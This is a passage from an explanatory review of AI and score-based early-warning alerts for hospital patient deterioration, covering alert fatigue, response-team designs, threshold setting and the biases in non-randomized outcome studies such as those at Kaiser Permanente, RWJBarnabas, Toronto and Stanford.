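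At the academic hospital, 2.2% of alerts were followed by ICU transfer or death within 12 hours, so nurses got about 44 false alerts for each true one. At the community hospital, 7.4% were, or about 13 false alerts for each true one. Bedoya and colleagues write that frontline nurses "generally ignored" the score. Dismissing every alert at the academic hospital would have been right 98% of the time, but the few true alerts matter far more than the false ones.

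The rate of ICU transfer or death was 6% lower after the launch at the academic hospital and 10% lower at the community hospital, but chance could explain both differences. The confidence intervals include reductions of up to 16% and 23%, so a modest benefit is still possible. However, nurses ignored the alerts, so any benefit probably didn't come from them.

Refitting NEWS to Duke's own patients made it more accurate. Nurses might have given the refitted score more attention, but the study can't show whether the main problem was the score or the decision to interrupt bedside nurses with its alerts.

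### Pages to a response team

Duke now uses a machine-learning model to estimate patients' risk of deteriorating within 12 hours, according to an April 2026 update from DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. The model recalculates the risk every 20 minutes for patients on intermediate and step-down units, which give closer care than an ordinary ward. If the risk is high enough, the system pages the response team's charge nurse.

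The system began sending pages at Duke University Hospital in May 2025. By mid-April 2026 it had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, or roughly 12 a day. DIHI gives the rate as 8.7 a day, perhaps because the team has since lengthened the pause after each page from four hours to six and excluded patients on comfort care. The pop-ups appeared 480 times a day, but they covered far more patients, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

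At Duke Raleigh Hospital, the nurse who gets the page reads the chart and briefly assesses the patient. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team. If the concern is milder, the nurse tells the doctor and the bedside nurse. In both cases the nurse checks the patient again over the next 24 hours and writes a note. The Raleigh team is comparing the number of pages with the number of notes, which should eventually give a response rate. DIHI has not yet reported a response rate or any patient outcomes.

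*Early warning scores and critical care transfer* (Nestor, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) examines an older system at Tallaght University Hospital in Dublin. Nurses there called an intensive care team for a NEWS of 7 or more, a score of 3 on any one vital sign, or any other concern. In three years the team answered 1,675 calls about 1,190 patients, and 23% of the calls led to a transfer to critical care. After many of the other calls, the team gave oxygen or antibiotics on the ward. Doctors decided after a call to limit treatment for 215 patients, 189 of whom died in hospital.

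The hospital had no separate staff for these calls, so each one took doctors and nurses away from an ICU that was nearly always full. Three-quarters of the calls came outside weekday working hours. Fewer than half of the ward patients who moved to critical care had triggered a call first. In quarterly checks, staff complied with the NEWS chart more than 85% of the time. But the researchers counted only calls that nurses made, so the study can't show how many high scores led to no call.

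### Remote nurses who check alerts first

A 700-bed academic hospital in Milwaukee tried remote screening in 2018. Three critical care nurses per shift watched the scores of every ward patient from a separate room. When an alert came up, one of them read the patient's record. At first they phoned the bedside nurse about every alert, but later they could dismiss those they judged false. The researchers don't name the score, but their description fits the Rothman Index.

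*Nursing implications of an early warning system implemented to reduce adverse events* (Braun, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports on 28 focus groups held with 227 bedside nurses a year after the system's launch. A phone call is harder to ignore than a pop-up, and one nurse complained that the remote team kept calling until somebody answered. But the calls rarely changed what the nurses did. Most said they already knew about the problem and were often treating the patient when the phone rang. One had been asked about a heart rate of 140 that she had just entered.

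The nurses objected less to the volume of calls than to their timing, to false alarms set off by subjective entries such as a patient's mood, and to callers who reported a number without suggesting what to do about it. The unit with the most calls averaged 111 a month, fewer than four a day. Some nurses valued having someone else watch their patients, and a few called the remote nurses for advice. Others wanted the hospital to spend the money on a larger rapid response team.

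Nurses gave these opinions in front of colleagues, in sessions of 10 to 25 minutes, and Braun and colleagues didn't check them against the records. Pointless calls may also be easier to remember than useful ones. Kaiser Permanente, whose Advance Alert Monitor also relies on remote nurses, had a better experience. Braun and colleagues note that before expanding the system, it ran a small pilot, included the remote nurses in practice runs, and wrote down who should do what. That preparation may matter more than the remote screening.

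### Colours and lists

An alert shown as a colour on a patient list interrupts nobody, but it is the hardest kind to study because staff who overlook a red name leave no record of a dismissed message. Hospitals still use these alerts widely. Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 14 deterioration systems that hospitals had tried on live data. Four sent alerts only to phones or pagers, four showed them only on a screen, and four did both.

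In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital whose record system shows colour-coded risk scores, pop-ups and reminders. The hospital had no logs of individual nurses' alerts or overrides to match with their answers, so the survey measured what nurses said they would do in written scenarios. In one scenario, the system rates a stable patient as high-risk and the nurse can dismiss the alert.

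### Why staff ignore alerts

In the Romanian survey, alert fatigue, the loss of responsiveness that comes from seeing too many alerts, was the factor most strongly associated with the intention to override. The nurses answered all the questions at one sitting, so the link could run the other way, with nurses who distrust the software finding its alerts more tiring. Only 47 of the nurses had received any formal introduction to the tools.

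Clej and colleagues also sort the nurses into those who over-trust AI (27%), those with balanced trust (41%) and those who resist it (32%). These labels are too strong, because the researchers formed the groups from answers about fatigue, moral distress, workload, sleep, resilience and team climate, not trust.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, found that staff dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for another purpose, and alerts that had nothing to do with their role. Some participants reported little fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A fatigue survey could therefore find low fatigue on a ward where staff no longer rely on the alerts.

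Wearable monitors make the same problem worse because they measure continuously. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) counted 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some hospitals, staff avoided the alarms or switched them off. This count gives small and large studies equal weight. However, *Nurses' experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards* (2025) concludes that the benefits nurses describe, such as feeling safer, seem to outweigh the practical drawbacks.

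### Do alerts tell staff anything new?

The Milwaukee nurses' main complaint applies to any score built on data that nurses enter. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* uses patients' records to review a year of such transfers from the wards of a 200-bed Norwegian hospital to its ICU or intermediate care unit. In 264 transfers, the patient had at least one complete NEWS in the previous 24 hours. The score had reached 5 in 164 of them (62%) and 7 in 121 (46%). Among the 37 patients who went straight to the main ICU, 78% had reached 5.

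How often NEWS flagged a patient depended heavily on what was wrong.

| Reason for transfer | Transfers | NEWS of 5 or more in the previous 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respiratory failure | 75 | 64 (85%) |
| Sepsis | 41 | 34 (83%) |
| Arrhythmia | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| Internal bleeding | 19 | 6 (32%) |
| Kidney or electrolyte problems | 17 | 4 (24%) |
| Heart attack or unstable angina | 15 | 2 (13%) |

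Patients in the lower rows can be in danger while their pulse, blood pressure and breathing still look fairly normal. Staff presumably moved them because of symptoms, blood tests or heart tracings, and so recognized the danger before it showed in the score.

To see whether high scores were new, the researchers then compared each patient's highest NEWS in the last 24 hours with the highest in the 48 hours before that. Among the 169 transfers with scores from both periods, the score had stayed level or fallen in 89, and only 27 patients had newly crossed the threshold of 5. Another 55 had reached 5 but had no earlier score for comparison. So a new alert could have prompted at most 82 of the 264 transfers (31%), and only 27 (10%) had a recorded new crossing. The paper reports those 27 as 16% because it divides by 169.

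The researchers conclude that something other than NEWS probably prompted the decision in the remaining 69%. That is hard to dispute for patients whom NEWS never flagged, but less clear for those with persistently high scores. A patient who has scored 8 for three days may be under close review because of that score, or the staff may have grown used to it. The review can't tell these cases apart because it reports scores, diagnoses and deaths, but not who came to the bedside or what treatment patients had before they moved. It also leaves out patients whom an early response kept out of intensive care, which makes NEWS look less useful than it may be.

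High scores were common among patients who stayed on the wards. In a later year, 2,077 of 11,310 admissions (18%) reached a score of 5 at some point, about 15 times the number of flagged patients who were transferred in 2019. On the ward for lung, cancer and blood diseases, a quarter of all readings were 5 or higher, compared with 4% on the ward for orthopaedic and ear, nose and throat surgery, so a nurse on the first ward learns much less from a 5.

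The paper also cites studies in which nurses' or doctors' overall impressions predicted deterioration or death at least as well as a formal score. Alerts could still be useful for some patients. The CONCERN team argues that a nurse may know a patient is deteriorating when the doctor does not, and version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model often gave a high score hours before the first order for tests or antibiotics. To test whether alerts give staff new information, a hospital could ask nurses, before they see the scores, which patients worry them, then look for alerts on patients no nurse had named.

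### When staff follow wrong advice

Staff can err by ignoring a correct alert or by believing a wrong one. Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied misplaced belief in a randomized trial published in 2023, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

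On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia likely in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it to about 62%, 11.3 points below their unaided accuracy.

According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the prediction, and 231 did not. The heatmap helped slightly when the model was good: accuracy rose 4.4 points with it and 2.9 without it. When the model was biased, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density, and the clinicians still didn't recover their accuracy. This weakens the assumption behind the FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a professional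 can review, since seeing the basis for a bad recommendation did not protect these clinicians from it.

The result applies only partly to wards. The clinicians in the trial had no other patients waiting, and the AI prediction was part of the case material, so they could hardly overlook it. They were choosing a diagnosis, whereas a deterioration alert prompts someone to go and look at a patient, which gives them a chance to find out that the alert was wrong. A wrong "high risk" on a ward therefore mostly wastes time. The closer parallel is a wrong "low risk", which could persuade a doctor to leave a worrying patient until morning. The trial didn't test that, and it included no bedside nurses.

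### Choosing the threshold, timing and recipient

Nearly all the teams in the 2023 review by van der Vegt and colleagues set their alert threshold by the workload that staff could manage, which was between 3 and 10 alerts a day per 100 patients. Limiting alerts this way lowered sensitivity, which ranged from 25% to 63%. One team lost about a fifth of its model's sensitivity when it cut alerts from 11.9 to 6 a day per 100 patients.

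Youden's index, a standard statistical method for setting an alert threshold, picks the value with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This treats a percentage point of each as equally valuable. If 100 of 10,000 readings precede deterioration, one more point of sensitivity catches one more reading, while one more point of specificity avoids 99 false alarms. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2026), a study at a South Korean hospital, compares Youden's index and similar methods with a threshold based on the number of alarms per 100 patient-days. Counting alarms is the more sensible starting point for a ward, though it can't show whether staff will respond to them.

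Timing involves a similar compromise. The teams aimed to predict events up to 12, 24 or 48 hours ahead. A late alert adds nothing to what staff know, and a very early one leaves them with no obvious next step. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers had built 12 such systems and found prediction horizons from 6 to 48 hours. Only four of the ten teams that reported a horizon gave a reason for it. Developers justified 44% of all the design decisions they reported.

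Most of the evidence on who should receive alerts comes from one American group. After a trial in which alerts to the ward's charge nurse made no difference to patients, the group sent them to the rapid response nurse instead and reported better results. Of the 14, only Kaiser Permanente used dedicated off-site staff.

Five of the 14 teams reported on deaths in hospital. Deaths fell for four of these teams, and the fall was statistically significant for one. The 2023 review links lower mortality to running both a silent test and a small pilot first, and to using simpler models with fewer than about 40 inputs. These links are weak. Three of the four teams with fewer deaths had run a silent test, but so had 71% of all the teams. All four had run a pilot, but a team can hardly report a change in deaths without trying its system on patients. The four also differed in whether they used one alert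 level or several and whether they sent messages or relied on a screen.

Van der Vegt and colleagues rated all of these mortality studies at moderate or serious risk of bias, mainly because the hospitals also trained staff and changed their procedures when they introduced the alerts. The Mayo Clinic team, whose model was the most accurate on old records, reported a rise in deaths.

Teams that ran these systems most often advised involving clinicians throughout, cutting false alarms, and attaching each alert to a named person and a specific action. That advice fits what went wrong in Milwaukee and at Duke, but it comes from the teams' experience, and no study in the review compared alerts with and without an agreed action.

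## Outcome studies without randomization

A hospital can't observe how a patient who triggered an alert would have fared without one, so researchers who want to know whether alerts save lives need a comparison group. Most hospitals introduce alerts without randomizing, which leaves researchers to use patients from earlier years, patients in hospitals or wards without alerts, or patients whose scores stopped just below the threshold. Most of these studies report that patients did better with alerts, but each comparison group can make ineffective alerts look beneficial in a different way.

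### Before and after at the same hospitals

The simplest design compares patients treated before and after a score's launch. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey health system, evaluated the EDI this way at 11 hospitals and published the results in NEJM AI in July 2026. When a patient's score reaches 60, the software sends a message to the rapid response team's phones. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. In-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the launch, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to the ICU did not rise significantly.

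After adjusting for differences between the earlier and later patients, the researchers found that the odds of death fell by 18%. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, overstates this as an 18% fall in mortality. A death rate of 23.1% corresponds to odds of 0.30 (0.231 / 0.769). Cutting those odds by 18% gives 0.246, or a death rate of 19.8%. The adjusted fall is therefore about 3.3 percentage points, or 14%, compared with 4.5 points in the raw figures.

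Adjusting for case mix reduced the difference from 4.5 to 3.3 points because the later patients had a lower risk of dying to begin with. Adjustment removes only the differences that the records capture. If the later patients were also less frail in ways nobody recorded, part of the remaining 3.3 points is due to that.

A secular trend, a gradual change that would have happened without the alerts, could also produce the result. Treatments improve, staffing changes, and respiratory infections rise and fall. RWJBarnabas was replacing its record system at the time. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the pilot began in May 2023 and the systemwide launch came in March 2024, with installation of Epic's software due to finish that October. New software can change what nurses record and how often, and the EDI depends on those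 records.

Another problem is that the score determines which patients count as high-risk. Suppose 1,000 patients reach a score of 60 in the year before the launch and 231 of them die. The next year, nurses take observations more often, which gives scores more chances to reach 60, and another 300 patients with a 4% risk of death join the group. The group now has 243 deaths among 1,300 patients, or 18.7%. The death rate has fallen by almost as much as it did at RWJBarnabas, even though no deaths were prevented.

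Researchers can check for this by reporting what share of all admissions reached the threshold in each period, and whether deaths fell among all ward patients. The early figures from RWJBarnabas are not enough to tell whether it happened there. In 2024 the health system claimed a 15% relative fall in inpatient mortality and about 100 lives saved in six months. Together, these figures imply only about 670 expected deaths in half a year across 12 hospitals. That seems too few to include every inpatient, so the 15% probably also describes a selected group.

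The rise in rapid response calls makes a real benefit more plausible, because it shows that staff acted on the alerts, but it probably can't explain all of the fall in deaths. Calls reached an extra 12.2 of every 100 high-risk stays, and adjusted deaths fell by about 3.3 per 100. If the extra calls accounted for the whole fall, roughly one in four of them saved a life, which would be remarkable for visits that mostly consist of oxygen, fluids and reassessment. Earlier calls to patients who would have had one anyway could explain some of the fall, but general improvements in care seem at least as likely.

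The researchers think the benefit probably came from staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the response team working together, not from the software alone. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

Winslow, Edelson and colleagues (2022) also used a historical comparison to test eCART, in *The Impact of a Machine Learning Early Warning Score on Hospital Mortality*. They reported lower mortality after the launch, but the hospitals had reorganized their rapid response system and changed its protocols at the same time. Edelson and Churpek, another coauthor, have a financial stake in eCART. eCART's better ranking of patients at Yale makes a benefit more believable than it would be for a weaker score, but it can't show how much of the fall in mortality came from eCART rather than the new protocols.

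### Comparison wards in Toronto

Researchers can subtract a secular trend if they also measure it somewhere without alerts. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) did this for CHARTwatch, a machine-learning score that Unity Health Toronto developed and used on the general internal medicine wards of its St. Michael's Hospital.

*Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* reports that the software was live from late 2020 to mid-2022. It messaged doctors and charge nurses three times a day at first, then hourly from January 2021, according to FMAI Hub's *AI-Powered Tool Reduces Hospital Death Risk by 26%, Study Reveals*. Each high-risk alert came with a set response pathway, and nurses also used the predictions to decide how closely to monitor patients and who should look after them.

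The study included 13,649 admissions to general medicine. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes the comparison group as 8,470 admissions to medical subspecialty units, which had no alerts. Researchers call the method difference-in-differences. On a ratio scale, it works like this:

effect = (death rate after / death rate before, with alerts) ÷ (death rate after / death rate before, without alerts)

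The University of Toronto (2024) reports that unanticipated deaths in general medicine fell by 26% after the launch. That figure compares the ward with its own past and does not account for changes on the comparison wards. If deaths on those wards had fallen by 10% over the same period, for example, the effect would be 0.74 / 0.90 = 0.82, a reduction of 18%.

The comparison wards improve the design but add uncertainty, because deaths are rare. If about 2% of patients died in both groups and admissions were split evenly between the two periods, the study would contain about 270 deaths in general medicine and 170 on the comparison wards. With so few deaths, chance alone could easily produce a ratio anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.5 even if the alerts had no effect, so a true reduction of 26% would be hard to detect.

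Using comparison wards also doesn't control for changes that affected only general medicine. The live period fell in the middle of the pandemic, and general medicine wards and specialist units may have taken quite different shares of COVID-19 patients.

Counting only unanticipated deaths is sensible, but alerts can lower that count without preventing any deaths. If an alert prompts a doctor to discuss comfort care earlier, the patient may still die on the same day, but the death can be classed as expected. Studies that count every death avoid this problem.

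### Staggered rollout at Kaiser Permanente

A health system can switch on alerts at one hospital after another and use the hospitals still waiting as a comparison group. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, used this design to study Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor as it spread to 19 hospitals in Northern California between August 2016 and February 2019. The three hospitals with the most expected deaths and transfers got the alerts first, in random order. The order of the other 16 depended on practical considerations such as geography and the availability of training teams.

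Ward staff did not see the score. When a patient's predicted risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reached 8%, a nurse working remotely read the record and contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. The doctor could then start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The rapid response nurses were available around the clock and had no patients of their own.

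Escobar and colleagues calculated the score from stored records for every patient, including those treated before the launch. They then compared 15,487 hospitalizations that reached the threshold at hospitals with live alerts with 28,462 that reached it at hospitals without them, some of which came from the year before the first launch. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. Their main model has roughly this form:

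log(risk of death) = hospital + curve over calendar time + β × (alerts live) + patient's age, illnesses, severity and so on

The hospital term removes permanent differences between hospitals, and the curve removes trends common to all 19. β then measures the change that came when a hospital went live. The model gives a relative risk of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The raw figures give 0.77, so trends and case mix accounted for part of the fall, and a simple before-and-after study would have overstated the benefit.

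Escobar and colleagues also looked at the 504,889 hospitalizations that never reached the alert threshold. The alerts could hardly have helped these patients directly, so a large improvement among them would have suggested another cause.

| Adjusted relative risk, alerts live versus not live | Patients who reached the threshold | Patients who never reached it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
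| ICU admission within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |
| Alive, at home and not readmitted at 30 days | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) |

Deaths fell clearly only among patients who reached the threshold, as expected if the alerts worked. This pattern also suggests that the program did not harm other patients by drawing nurses away from them. But ICU admissions fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the alerts probably did not cause most of that reduction.

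The researchers couldn't determine how the alerts reduced deaths. They saw no clinically important differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments patients received or how their care directives changed. Patients in the alert group were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that doesn't explain why fewer died. The alerts may have led staff to give the same treatments sooner, but the records couldn't show exactly when clinicians acted after an alert. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could also have produced the result. Each hospital introduced the training and the alerts together, so the staggered schedule can't separate their effects.

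The schedule also gives less protection at its start and end. Until January 2017 only one hospital had live alerts, and from late November 2018 only one was still waiting. The analysis counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. If follow-up ended with the study, this would have made the alert group's death rate look too low, because every hospital was live by the final month. But this can't explain much of the difference. About 1,000 patients a month reached the threshold, and leaving out the final month would raise the alert group's death rate from 15.8% to at most about 17%, still well below the comparison group's 20.4%.

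The study's estimate of 520 deaths avoided each year is a little high. The researchers also estimated that the program avoided 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible hospitalizations, which is about 460 deaths a year across about 153,000 eligible hospitalizations. The higher number seems to include patients admitted straight to intensive care, whom the program didn't cover. This difference of about 60 deaths matters less than the uncertainty in the estimate of 520, which has a confidence interval of 209 to 831.

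### Three Korean hospitals without a response team

Kim and colleagues also call their study of DeepCARS a staggered implementation, but it is closer to a before-and-after study. It covers 164,761 ward admissions at three South Korean hospitals from January 2022 to June 2025. The hospitals displayed the score beside the vital signs and trained staff to interpret it, but they hired nobody and required no particular response. Four of the nine authors work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

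| | Before DeepCARS | With DeepCARS | Adjusted rate ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions | 70,933 | 93,828 | |
| Cardiac arrests on the ward | 102 (0.14%) | 108 (0.12%) | 0.79 (0.65–0.96) |
| Deaths in hospital | 897 (1.26%) | 983 (1.05%) | 0.85 (0.79–0.90) |

The hospitals with and without DeepCARS overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024. The main model left out the calendar year for that reason, so its estimate of the DeepCARS effect includes any improvement over time. An analysis that matched patients from the same hospital and year gave ratios of 0.71 (0.57–0.89) for deaths and 0.73 (0.40–1.32) for arrests. The interval for arrests includes 1, so this analysis can't confirm that DeepCARS prevented any arrests.

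The main confidence interval for arrests also looks too narrow. With 102 and 108 events, chance alone should produce an interval of about 0.60 to 1.04 around the ratio of 0.79, a range that includes no effect. An interval calculated the same way for deaths would still exclude no effect.

The later patients may have been in less danger. Their recorded severity was slightly higher, but only 1.3% of them reached the DeepCARS alert threshold, compared with 1.9% of the earlier patients, whose scores the researchers calculated afterwards. This 30% fall was larger than the fall in arrests or deaths. Alerts can't easily reduce the number of patients who have a first alert, because staff can respond only after it happens. Better care prompted by scores below the threshold might have reduced that number, but a change in the patients or in how nurses recorded vital signs is a simpler explanation.

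A mass resignation of trainee doctors also disrupted South Korean hospitals in 2024, overlapping with nearly all of the later period at one of the three study hospitals. Kim and colleagues reply that all three hospitals improved although they started at different times. This is a reasonable point, but a gradual trend shared by the three hospitals could also explain the improvement.

Recorded cardiac arrests may also fall because more patients agree to forgo resuscitation and are no longer counted when their hearts stop. Kim and colleagues checked for this by counting deaths after attempted resuscitation among patients who had no do-not-resuscitate order at the start. The ratio was 0.94 (0.76–1.15), which gives little sign of such a shift but doesn't rule it out.

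After the launch, 85 of the 108 patients who arrested had a poor neurological outcome, compared with 63 of 102 before. Arrests with a poor outcome were about as common as before, at 9.1 per 10,000 admissions compared with 8.9, so the whole decline in the arrest rate was in arrests from which patients recovered well. Kim and colleagues suggest that DeepCARS prevented the more reversible arrests. If so, it prevented those that would have done the least lasting harm, but the numbers are small enough that the pattern could be due to chance.

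### Wards side by side

Comparing patients treated at the same time removes secular trends from the comparison. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a 2024 study of 2,740 adults on four medical-surgical units in New York. The software produced alerts for patients in both groups, but sent them to nurses, doctors or the rapid response team in only one. Because the same software scored both groups, high-risk patients were defined the same way in each.

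The weakness is that the study compared only four wards. If their death rates without alerts were 2%, 2%, 3% and 3%, then of the six ways to pick two wards for alerts, one would make alerts appear to cut deaths by a third, one would make them appear to raise deaths by half, and four would show no difference. Adding patients wouldn't help, because the difference lies between the wards. Researchers can adjust for patients' recorded illnesses, but not for differences such as an unusually good charge nurse. The title of Mount Sinai's announcement is therefore stronger than a comparison of four wards can support.

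### Patients whose doctors responded

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, compared patients on the same wards in the same year, grouped by how staff responded to an alert. In 2023, the model, DeepCARS, flagged 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions at Inha University Hospital in South Korea. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours of the first alert in 1,409 of these admissions. The other 1,497 became the "usual care" group.

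Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of patients with a response and 2.07% of those without one (adjusted risk ratio 0.54, 0.20–0.88). In-hospital mortality was 1.70% and 2.74%, respectively. Despite the large differences, this comparison is the weakest of all the studies, because patients were grouped by whether they received a response.

One problem is that patients count as having a response only if they do not arrest before staff arrive. Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients, staff plan to respond to 500 of them, and the response has no effect. Ten patients in each half have a cardiac arrest. If three of the ten in the first half arrest before staff arrive, they count as patients without a response. The study then finds 7 arrests among 497 patients with a response (1.4%) and 13 among 503 without one (2.6%). The ratio is 0.54, the same as Park and colleagues report, even though the response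 had no effect. Statisticians call this immortal time bias, because patients in the response group could not have had an arrest before the response. How far it affected Park and colleagues' result depends on how many arrests came in the first hours and whether the researchers treated resuscitation itself as a response.

Park and colleagues' survival curves have the same fault. Park and colleagues measured survival from the response in one group and from the alert in the other, which leaves out the dangerous hours before the response for the first group only.

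The reasons some patients got no response could also affect the comparison. The rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7:00 to 18:00, and many of the patients without a response arrived outside those hours, when the hospital had fewer staff overall. Patients without a response were two years older on average and had higher NEWS totals on admission (1.71 compared with 1.39) but lower totals at the time of the alert (3.76 compared with 4.11), so these differences don't all bias the results in the same direction. The researchers planned to adjust for other illnesses and initial severity but couldn't collect the data.

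Park and colleagues also point out that patients who waited 20 to 24 hours for a response had ten times as many bad outcomes as those who waited less than four hours. Immortal time bias can't explain this, since patients must survive 20 hours to wait that long. But staff may well have responded after 20 hours because the patient was visibly getting worse. A night or weekend admission would also lead to both a long wait and a higher risk.

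Like the study of the three hospitals, this one has authors from VUNO. The researchers registered it in November 2024, almost a year after it ended, so there is no public evidence that they chose the groups and outcomes before seeing any results. Arrests were more than 20 times as common among alerted patients as among other ward patients, which is good evidence that alerted patients are in danger but poor evidence that responding to the alerts prevented arrests.

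### Patients just above and just below the threshold

A regression discontinuity study compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with patients who score just below it. If the threshold is 65, a patient who scores 66 triggers an alert and one who scores 64 does not, though the first is hardly sicker. Within this narrow band of scores, which patients trigger an alert is almost random.

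Risk still rises a little with each point, so researchers fit a line on each side of the threshold and measure the gap where the lines meet it:

outcome = a + b(S − 65) + τA + d·A(S − 65)

Here S is the patient's score, and A is 1 if the score reached 65 and 0 if it didn't. The coefficients b and d let the lines below and above the threshold have different slopes, and τ is the jump at the threshold, which is the estimated effect of the alert. Suppose the share of patients with a bad outcome rises by one percentage point for each point of score and reaches 40% just below the threshold. Without an alert, it should also be about 40% just above. If it instead drops to 30% at the threshold and then starts rising again, τ is −10 percentage points.

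*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applies this design to the EDI on four general medicine units of one academic hospital, from January 2021 to November 2022. According to *The Hospitalist*, the hospital was Stanford's and the threshold was 65. An alert prompted the patient's nurses and doctors to confer. The outcome was a rapid response call, an ICU transfer or a cardiac arrest during the stay.

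The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients. For patients at the threshold, the alerts were associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the outcome (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). If that estimate is right, about ten patients need an alert to prevent one event, but the interval allows for anything from 5 to 125. The researchers found no jump in the measured patient characteristics at the threshold, which supports the assumption that the groups on either side of it were alike.

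This design deals with more biases than the others. Both groups were on the same wards in the same months, under the same trained staff, so a secular trend, a general improvement in care or a gradual change in case mix can't produce a jump at 65. The main remaining worries are the small number of patients, the outcome and the way the score moves.

The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 4.9 points, so an estimate had to be nearly 10 points or more to be statistically significant. If the true reduction were 4 points, the result would have been significant only if chance had more than doubled the estimate. The true reduction is therefore probably smaller than the estimated 10.4 points.

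Stanford's outcome includes calls to the rapid response team, which an alert could change without changing the patient's health. If an alert brings the ward nurse and doctor together and they handle the problem, they may not call the team, and the event count falls by one. At RWJBarnabas, the alert went straight to the team, and the researchers treated the rise in calls as a sign of success. Under Stanford's outcome, those extra calls would have counted against the same score. Counting only cardiac arrests would avoid this problem, but they are too rare to study in 963 patients.

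Because the score updates during the stay, researchers must also choose which score to use for each patient. If they use the highest, a patient whom the alert helps recover at 66 stays at 66, while a patient who keeps deteriorating climbs to 80 and leaves the narrow band around the threshold of 65. The group just above the threshold would then contain too many patients who recovered. Using the first score near the threshold, or the highest score before any alert, would reduce this problem.

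The result also applies only to patients with scores near 65. Patients who score 85 may benefit more from an alert because they are in greater danger, or less because staff already know about them.

### Separating the score from the changes around it

Each of these studies is open to some bias, but their weaknesses differ, so they are more useful together than any one is alone.

| Study | Guards well against | Remains open to |
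| --- | --- | --- |
| RWJBarnabas, EDI | recorded differences in illness | trends, more low-risk patients reaching 60, training |
| Winslow and colleagues, eCART | | trends, new response protocols |
| Verma and colleagues, CHARTwatch | trends across the whole hospital | changes on general medicine wards only, the response pathway |
| Escobar and colleagues, Advance Alert Monitor | trends, lasting differences between hospitals | training and staffing that arrived with the alerts |
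| Kim and colleagues, DeepCARS | added staff and required responses | trends, case mix |
| Mount Sinai | trends, selection by the score | differences between wards |
| Park and colleagues, DeepCARS | trends, added staff | who got a response, and who survived to get one |
| Stanford, EDI | trends, case mix, general training | chance, an outcome that depends on staff decisions |

Bundled interventions, in which a hospital makes several changes at once, are the hardest problem to solve with better statistics. At Kaiser Permanente, the bundle included the score, the remote nurses, rapid response nurses with no other patients, standard rescue and palliative care procedures, and training. Any one of these might have saved lives without the others. The rapid response nurses might have done as much good if they had used NEWS to decide which patients to see.

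A health system that can copy Kaiser Permanente's whole program has good reason to expect fewer deaths, whichever part of it works. But a hospital that can afford only the software needs to know whether the software works alone. Escobar and colleagues point out that their program spread the cost of the remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which many health systems couldn't do. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that a rapid response system costs a medium-sized American hospital more than a million dollars over five years. Their own study comes closest to testing software alone, but it is among the least able to separate an intervention's effect from trends over time.

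The Stanford study comes closer to isolating the alert's effect, because patients with scores on both sides of 65 had the same nurses and doctors with the same training. But the study can't separate the alert's effect from that of the conversation it prompted, and a simpler score might have prompted the same conversation. To measure what a better score adds, a hospital could give all its wards the same response team and rules, then use the new score to trigger calls on some wards and NEWS on the others. Escobar and colleagues similarly suggest future research on how much of the benefit comes from the predictive model and how much from the rescue and palliative care that follow it.

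## Randomized trials of alert systems

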